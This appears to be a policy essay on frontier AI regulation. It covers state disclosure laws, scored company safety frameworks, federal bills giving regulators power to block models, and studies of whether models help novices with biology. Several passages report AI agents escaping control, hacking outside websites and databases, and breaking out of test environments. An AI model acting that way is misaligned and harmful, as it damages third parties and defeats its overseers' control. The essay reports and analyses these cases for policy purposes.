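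A more basic weakness of all three laws is that they require a company to describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards and outside assessors but set no minimum for any of them. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, the legally safest framework is one that promises little. The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

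The incident rules also have gaps. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer might well not have to report a model that got out of its control and broke into other organisations' computers but hurt nobody. Ziosi cites models that have gained unauthorised access to outside databases as evidence that once-hypothetical risks are now real. She says California must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

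*California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague agreement. It called the law "foundational but limited". Supporters of SB 53 could accept that description, since Ziosi also calls the law a first step. They disagree with the law's critics about how much the public can rely on disclosure in the meantime.

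### What the frameworks promise

Since the laws enforce whatever companies promise, it matters what the promises are. Stelling and colleagues, who did the study at the organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They took practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 65 criteria in four groups:

- identifying risks;
- analysing them, which includes setting thresholds;
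- treating them with safeguards;
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

Each group counted equally. Each framework received a score from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and a firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than an optional one ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

| Company | Governance | Safeguards | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
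|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
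| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The researchers graded documents, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not measure how safe its models are or what share of its responsibilities the company meets. A company that promised everything and did nothing would score higher than a careful one with a short framework. The researchers also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was set at a sensible level. Other rankings differ from theirs. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

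The low totals partly reflect a high standard, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices and frontier AI has had only a few years. The gap between the typical framework and the best existing commitments is harder to excuse. As the bottom row of the table shows, a company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the techniques are old and well understood. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. For risk analysis, though, even the best commitments combined score only 39%, and perhaps nobody yet knows how to do it well.

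Some of the results bear on whether outsiders can hold a company to its framework. The companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But the standard they are supposed to apply in those decisions remains vague. All twelve scored below 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. None scored above 10% for looking for kinds of danger not yet listed. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none offered proof that its safeguards were strong enough for its own thresholds.

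When companies do commit to an outside audit, the audit may not address this problem. Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Illinois audit has much the same limit.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies themselves than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. That seems right, but the study also supports disclosure. Four researchers could compare twelve companies' frameworks criterion by criterion only because the companies had published them, and each company can now see which of its rivals' commitments it lacks.

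### Promises kept, changed and broken

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The twelve in the table did so. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Six failures are a poor result, because publishing a framework is about the easiest promise a developer can make when it writes the framework itself.

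The clearest broken promise is that of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In its framework, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model report. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

The August version weakened other commitments too. In February xAI promised to have outside teams test its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances to a statement that it "may" do so. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it might have tightened its internal practice at the same time, but outsiders cannot check. Disclosure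 did at least let them see that the commitments had changed.

OpenAI also dropped a commitment to look for new categories of risk. An early version of its framework set up a dedicated effort to do this and acknowledged that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. By the time of the 2025 study, no company's framework contained a comparable process.

Anthropic's change was more open but probably mattered more. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that scored highest in the study committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version, which removed its commitments to pause regardless of what competitors did. The company published its reasoning at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as proof that developers can revise their frameworks transparently. Their scores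 predate the change, so Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that is no longer in force.

A commitment to pause is worth having because it binds a company when stopping would harm its business. A company that can withdraw the commitment as that moment approaches has only stated an intention. There is a serious case against such promises, because if one developer stops while its competitors carry on, the public faces much the same danger from the competitors' models, and the company that stopped has less money and influence with which to reduce it. But this was equally true when Anthropic made its promise.

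The new laws would treat these cases differently. A large developer covered by SB 53 would break the law, and could be fined, if it released a model without describing its risk assessments, as xAI did with Grok 4. The developer could still weaken its safety framework, as long as it justified the change within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its commitment and explained why, which is all SB 53 requires.

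Developers' kept testing promises are harder to count than broken ones, because a company that runs every promised test and finds nothing alarming leaves only a few pages in a model report, and a company that cut corners could publish the same pages. The public record therefore cannot show how often developers keep them. It does show that voluntary disclosure was uneven. California's legislature drew the same conclusion in SB 53, which opens with a finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

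### What would show that disclosure is enough

The best evidence would come from repeating developers' tests. Outsiders with full access would have to choose a sample themselves, concentrating on results just below a threshold, and rerun those tests. If they nearly always reached the same conclusion as the developer, that would be good reason to trust the results nobody reran. An embedded assessor, who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as staff, would be well placed to rerun the tests, but none of the three state laws requires it.

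A second kind of evidence would be a company accepting an expensive delay to follow its own framework. Suppose its model crosses one of its published thresholds shortly before a planned launch, and the company postpones the launch until its safeguards meet the standard it had already set. That would show that the framework can restrain the company that wrote it. If the company revised the threshold instead, that would show that the framework can't, even if the company explained the change well.

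Incident reports offer another check on disclosure, which is working if states usually learn of serious incidents from the developer rather than from victims or journalists. California must publish a yearly summary of incidents starting in January 2027, but it will be anonymous and combine all companies, so only officials will be able to make this comparison for each developer. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

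None of this would settle the matter if developers disclosed everything they knew and still missed something important. If an independent tester found a single dangerous capability that a company had overlooked, that would be stronger evidence against relying on disclosure than a dozen late reports, because stricter deadlines and larger fines can fix late reporting.

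## Two arguments that testing is not enough

Suppose an independent tester found a dangerous capability that a company had overlooked. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the company could disclose the finding and release the model anyway, as long as its own safety framework allowed this. Some critics conclude that testing needs a binding standard and an official with the power to stop a release. Others doubt that stopping one model would achieve much, because they think the harm AI does depends mostly on who uses it and how well everyone else has prepared.

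### Information without power

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, which was drafting an AI law. They included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and groups that work only on AI safety, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which published the letter. Two days earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), to let the federal government block unsafe models, and to override state AI laws.

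The signatories asked that the government "set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI", that independent audits be compulsory, and that states remain free to pass stricter laws. They acknowledged that companies had become more open, but pointed out that companies decide how far voluntary openness goes. They also accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about unreleased models that had escaped control. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes one such case, which came to light early that month. In May, a group of OpenAI agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other, and OpenAI officials reportedly knew about it for weeks without telling the public.

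Sexton (2026) goes further than the letter, which did not explicitly ask for a power to block releases. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton calls for a compulsory review of every frontier model before release and says a model that fails should stay off the market. Under the voluntary system, a developer can withdraw from testing at any time, which Sexton says nobody would accept in other industries that pose safety threats.

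Together, the two documents make a strong argument that a test result changes what happens only if someone who learns of it is both able and willing to act. The developer can hold a model back, but this costs it money and may lose it customers to a rival. Officials may be more willing to act, but under a voluntary scheme they can only ask the developer to hold the model back.

Publishing the result would not solve this problem. Crash-test ratings improve cars partly because buyers would be the ones in the crash. A company that wants a model to write software has much less reason to care that the same model did badly on a test about weapons, since the likely victims are strangers.

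The argument is weaker on what the standard should be, because the signatories say who should set it but not how safe a model would have to be. They also say recent incidents make it "clear" that advanced AI poses substantial catastrophic risks. Agents that break into websites are good evidence that companies can lose control of their models, but much weaker evidence that a model could cause mass deaths. But the case for binding rules doesn't depend on the claim about catastrophic risks, because breaking into other people's computers is already a crime when a person does it.

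### The three proposals before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, noted in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* that the draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. In July the two representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which added emergency powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by 4 December there were three proposals to let the government block dangerous models. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

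| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Standard | No binding federal safety standard | The conditions for a licence | Safety standards set by the government |
| How the government stops a model | It orders a halt | It withholds approval | It blocks the release or orders a halt |
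| If the government does nothing | The developer can release the model | The developer cannot release the model | The developer must still meet the standards |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act set out a system of private verifiers. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the strictest duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each of these companies would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation and let it see unredacted records at any time. The verifier would assess the company's framework, governance and safeguards, but would not have to approve each model before release. Sexton complains that the bill never requires anyone to make that decision.

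The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected harm from catastrophes. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily, though many people would be alarmed by a 1% chance of such a disaster. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The verdict therefore depends on a probability that no current test can estimate very precisely.

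A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines the phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a sufficiently large disaster. Read literally, this is broader than the phrase suggests, because it covers a risk that already exists even if the disaster is not close.

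*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from that July, described the bill as mainly a way to give the government visibility into AI development, with emergency powers added. That still seems a fair description of the revised version, which Trahan has put forward without Obernolte's formal support. The biggest known change is to the July bill's limits on states, which would have stopped them from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Those limits were aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

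Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service, it is meant to provide "much-needed oversight" of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. It would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said only legislation could make every company accept them.

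The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, comes closer to that idea. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

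The sponsors describe the bill differently. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy talks about clear rules and "an outside set of eyes", which could equally describe the audits in Illinois. The outline came out before the draft, and Beyer said then that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

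None of these systems would take effect soon. If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would not apply until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had become law on the same date, it would have required the main regulations by late August 2027, and companies' frameworks and first audits by March 2028. Hashim and colleagues give no start date for the MONITOR Act. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

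### Delay

Opponents of approval systems fear that regulators will be slow, and Sexton admits that they have a point. Developers release new models every few months, while the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. In June 2026, for example, it approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years.

Much of the delay would depend on money. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing OpenAI's proposal for compulsory assessments before release, observed that such a requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If the five or so leading developers each released four important models a year, and a thorough test took a team four weeks, testing them all would take one team 80 weeks. A single team working 48 weeks a year would finish 12 tests and leave eight models waiting, while two teams would finish all 20 with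 time to spare. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million (ABC News said $10 million) and wants at least $100 million. The institute also suggests that with so few companies to cover, government testers might be faster than a private industry built from scratch.

More teams would not remove the delay entirely, because each test would still take four weeks and developers constantly update their models. The July FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write criteria for which updates need a new test. If the criteria are too strict, minor improvements will have to wait for testing, and if they are too loose, a developer could add a powerful new tool to an approved model without another review.

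The bills also differ in who bears the burden when the government is slow. Under the FRONTIER Act a developer can release its model unless the Secretary acts, so the public bears the risk while officials decide. Under the MONITOR Act the developer has to wait, and so do customers who would benefit from the model, including those who would use it to find and fix faults in their own software. Licensing therefore makes most sense for dangers that nobody can undo after release. For ordinary fraud, an order to halt a model already on sale would probably be enough.

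### Political misuse

A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block one because it dislikes the company. Sexton acknowledges that the current administration or a future one could abuse such a power. But he argues that the government can already veto releases and does so without clear rules, most visibly in June 2026, when an export-control directive suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also treats this episode as a reason to create a transparent and lawful process.

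The July FRONTIER Act is the best evidence that Congress could limit the power. The Secretary's first order would expire after 45 days. A second order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds.

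These limits would still leave room for abuse. Two consecutive orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days, longer than the gap between many releases, so a developer might win in court only after its product was out of date. The Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. Licensing may be easier to abuse than emergency orders, because an official can leave an application unanswered, and a company will find that harder to challenge than a written order.

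Stronger protection for developers also makes it harder to stop a model that really is dangerous. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave the decision to a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The political objection is nonetheless a better argument for strict procedures than for having no law, because without a law both the developer and the public depend on the president's goodwill.

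### Standards written too early

Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verifiers. He made the third objection in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

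The July FRONTIER Act adopted much of this approach. A verifier applying for a licence would have to submit its own plan for tests and measurements and explain how it would keep them up to date. The regulator would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. It would also have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

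This avoids fixed rules, but it gives up much of what the September letter asked for. If two verifiers use different methods, the same model might pass with one and fail with the other, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. The same government standard would apply to everyone. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would give officials time to write one, but the models would have changed by the time the standard was finished.

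The objection is strongest against fixed pass marks. If a law set the pass mark at 90%, the unstable scores that Stanovsky and colleagues found would determine which products people may buy. The objection is weaker against emergency orders, which can rest on other evidence. If an agent has already broken into several companies' computers, the Secretary does not need a mature science of evaluation to order its developer to stop running it.

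### Defences outside the model

The second argument rests on a different view of where harm comes from, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for scepticism about AI hype, set out in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples was phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The text of a phishing email can look just like an ordinary business message. The harm lies in the link or attachment, which the model that wrote the text may never have access to. Email filters and web browsers can check links and attachments, so Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the main defences belonged there.

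In November 2026 the two developed this into a wider political position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They call for institutional reform and say the most neglected defence against AI risks is society's resilience, meaning its ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whichever model was involved.

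A made-up example shows why this might be the better use of effort. Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 attempted break-ins a year, half of them with one company's model, and 10% of the targets have not fixed the software fault the criminals exploit. Then 100 attempts succeed. If the company improves its safeguards to block 80% of the attempts made with its model, the number falls to 60 if the blocked criminals give up, but stays at 100 if they all switch to another model. If instead half of the vulnerable targets fix their software, the number falls to 50 whichever model the criminals use.

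How easily people can switch models is therefore central to the dispute. If open models stay only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, blocking a dangerous closed model mostly delays access to similar capabilities by a few months. That delay would help a great deal, but only if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems.

There are two well-known defences of this kind in biology. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening applies equally whether the customer got advice from an AI model, a textbook or a university course. But it protects the public only if nearly all suppliers do it properly.

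The other defence is disease surveillance, in which health authorities watch hospital reports, laboratory results and sometimes sewage for signs of an outbreak. It also works for natural epidemics, so the money is well spent even if no attack ever comes. But surveillance helps only after people are infected. It can shorten an epidemic, but if the disease spreads fast, even a quick response could come too late for many people. Resilience is therefore a weaker substitute for control over models in biology than in computer security, where most single failures do limited damage.

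To repair software, someone has to find the fault, the maker has to write a correction (a patch), and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. AI can speed up finding faults and writing patches, but installing them often depends on a small technical staff who cannot switch off a hospital's computers in the middle of the day. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have this kind of organisational limit in mind, and testing a model will not remove it.

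American proposals already include some of the measures that would help. Sexton wants the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats, and the government's cybersecurity agency to update its plans for responding to incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended an existing law on sharing information about cyber threats until 2035. Such measures attract less attention and face less opposition than the power to block a model.

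The resilience argument is weaker for agents that act against their instructions. Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". No malicious user was involved in those cases. Better-defended websites would have suffered less, but the harm began with the model's behaviour and its developer's failure to contain it. Expecting the victims to have had stronger defences would also leave the losses with people who had no part in building the model. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would make the developer bear those losses, and the developer is best placed to prevent the next escape.

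### What defenders need to know

Supporters of testing can reasonably reply to the resilience argument that defenders need to know what they are defending against. A power company with ten security staff cannot prepare for everything. If tests show that the newest models can find faults in industrial control software but still struggle to exploit them, the company knows what to fix first and roughly how urgent it is. Without such results, it must guess from rumours and developers' advertising.

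Recent events support this. Hashim and colleagues report that, in the first week of December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Upgrading encryption is purely a resilience measure, since it protects data against any attacker, but information about AI from the two developers made it urgent.

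In a similar case in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether DNA suppliers' screening software could recognise dangerous proteins after specialised AI design tools had altered them. The software could not do so reliably. The researchers then helped to develop and distribute patches that greatly improved detection. The test was useful because it covered the screening software as well as the AI. Suppliers could not have learned which part of their systems to repair from a study of the design tools alone.

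Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. In their 2024 essay, they argued that red-teaming should serve mainly as an early warning of new dangers and that third parties should lead it. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is subtitled "The importance of independent evaluation". But Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that a model which passes its tests is safe, or that society can relax because the most careful companies' models refuse harmful requests.

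### A permit or a warning

The two arguments require different things from tests. Supporters of binding approval need results that can justify a decision against a company able to mount a strong legal challenge. That requires agreed methods and a threshold fixed in advance. It also makes false alarms a serious problem, because each one keeps a useful product off the market. These supporters accept testing as evidence for a regulator's decision, but reject it as the main tool when nobody has to act on the results. Their position depends more on good tests than Clark's does, since a regulator with a veto and a poor test will block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

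Supporters of resilience accept testing as a guide to what society should prepare for, but think the larger effort should go into the preparation. Test results too unreliable for deciding whether a company may sell its product may still be good enough for hospitals and laboratories to learn what to expect, provided that the results arrive early and contain enough detail. A false alarm might lead a hospital to install a patch sooner than necessary, which does little harm and will probably do some good.

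Sexton's memo proposes releasing models in stages, which both sides could support. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first so that they could find and fix weaknesses before anyone else had it. Someone would need the authority to delay the general release, and defenders would need enough staff to use the extra time. Tests would help decide how long the first stage should last.

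## Can tests show whether a model helps people make biological weapons?

Because a fast-spreading disease could outrun any response, governments have an unusually strong reason to learn in advance whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers approach the answer through a chain of claims:

1. A model answers hard questions about biology as well as experts do.
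2. A novice with the model does better on paper than a similar novice with only the internet.
3. The novice also does better in a laboratory.
4. A malicious person with the model becomes more able to cause harm.

Public studies have tested the first three claims, but the last still depends on judgement. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next, and the evidence is much weaker for laboratory work than for desk work.

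### Exams for experts

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which has questions on how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on whether models refuse dangerous requests about biology, places the test one step closer to laboratory work than tests of book knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial.

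*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts averaged only 22%. That is better than it sounds, because the scoring is harsh. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct one. Someone guessing at random would get at most about one question in 16 right.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has seen the same pattern. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, staff put more than 280 open-ended biology questions to models and to people with doctorates or similar experience. Models overtook the humans early in 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher. The best models also did up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice about experiments that had gone wrong.

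These exams are more informative when a model fails them. A model that knows less than a specialist probably can't stand in for one, and the METR essay says companies relied on this until recently to help rule out danger. Models now outscore the specialists, so the exams can no longer be used this way. But high scores don't show that a novice could use the model's knowledge, because experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details.

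Newer tests are designed to more closely resemble everyday lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent must interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Earlier tests mostly used charts and pictures that scientists had selected for publication. The new tasks should give a better idea of how useful a model is as an assistant, but they still don't measure how well a person performs with its help.

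### Novices at a desk

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with models or without, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Everyone could search the internet, and people working with models could also use several leading systems from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

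Novices with models gave about three and a half times as many correct answers as the controls, a large gain, with accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. However, the paper labels that interval an odds ratio, which exaggerates the effect when read as a ratio of accuracies. Odds are correct answers divided by wrong ones, so 5% accuracy gives odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives about 0.22, or 18% accuracy, which fits the paper's other figures.

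On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, which was higher than the experts' score. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without models and 41% with them, while experts scored 31%. Experts outscored novices with models only in molecular biology, by 33% to 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models.

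Models gave no advantage in one of the eight sets, a long virology design task for which both groups received the published paper behind it. The groups scored about the same, 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper took away much of the models' advantage, because nobody had to search for the right source. If so, some of the uplift in the other tasks came from finding information faster. But the virology result is less reliable than the others, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

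Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, nearly twice the score of the assisted novices. The novices were apparently poor at recognising when the model was right, so more skilled users could get more help from the same model.

Two other features of the study call for caution. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and written questions, so those results depend heavily on how these ten happened to work. The paper's summary also says that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the detailed results, however, that figure counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty, which could include people who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

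The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write a plan for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely". Here too, the odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the group using models had done so, whereas being 4.7 times as likely would mean 94%.

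Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested the ability in a real laboratory. The institute says it used laboratory work to check its scoring, and that this work confirmed selected plans were feasible. This is good evidence that the scores are meaningful, but not that the non-experts could have carried out the plans themselves.

Developers also run their own paper trials, often with very few participants. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier studies with eight to ten participants, and note that Anthropic's trials found notable gains in planning, which contributed to a stricter safety classification for Claude Opus 4. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, which compared novices using the AI company's new model, Beam, with novices using an existing one, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain.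 The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

Reflection's choice of comparison matters as much as the size of its trial. It tested whether Beam would add to the danger from a model people could already use. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release Beam, but if both models helped novices a great deal, the two groups would score about the same. Such comparisons, like Meta's promise to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" harm, could let the total danger grow unnoticed.

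### Into the laboratory

People can follow a correct plan and still fail because they contaminate their samples or don't notice that something looks wrong. Biologists call the skill that prevents such mistakes "tacit knowledge" because people learn it through practice and find it hard to put into words.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey et al. (2025) tried to measure the effect of AI assistance on ten colleagues who had never worked in a laboratory. The volunteers had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The pilot took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which says OpenAI supplied the AI models.

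On the first attempt, three of the five volunteers with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that wide in its favour would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had finished. The paper reports three for the control group, but it describes only one person finishing on the first attempt and one more later, which makes two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck.

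The pilot was more useful for what the researchers saw people do. While they were designing it, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how a model helps or hinders people, and less on statistical significance. That may be good advice for improving a model, but it would not help a regulator who has to know whether there is any uplift.

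The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, described it in a short account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in a full paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The non-profit recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

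Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received only safety training and a general four-hour introduction to AI models, and had to work out for themselves how to do each task. The developers' safety filters were off. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues registered success in all three as the main outcome in advance. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

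The separate tasks gave a slightly different picture.

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded without |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The gap in the cell task was close to statistically significant (P = 0.059). It was significant (P = 0.025) when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But with four main tasks, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in ten. People with models also succeeded in the cell task about six days sooner.

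Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the model group was ahead on 21 (Active Site reports 16 of 17). This count overstates the evidence because the same people went through all the steps of a task, so a group with a few more persistent members would lead at most of them. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so the estimate is more a reason to run another trial than a reliable finding.

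The participants' opinions of the models are consistent with a small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of them, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Those who used models most were no more likely to succeed at the cell task.

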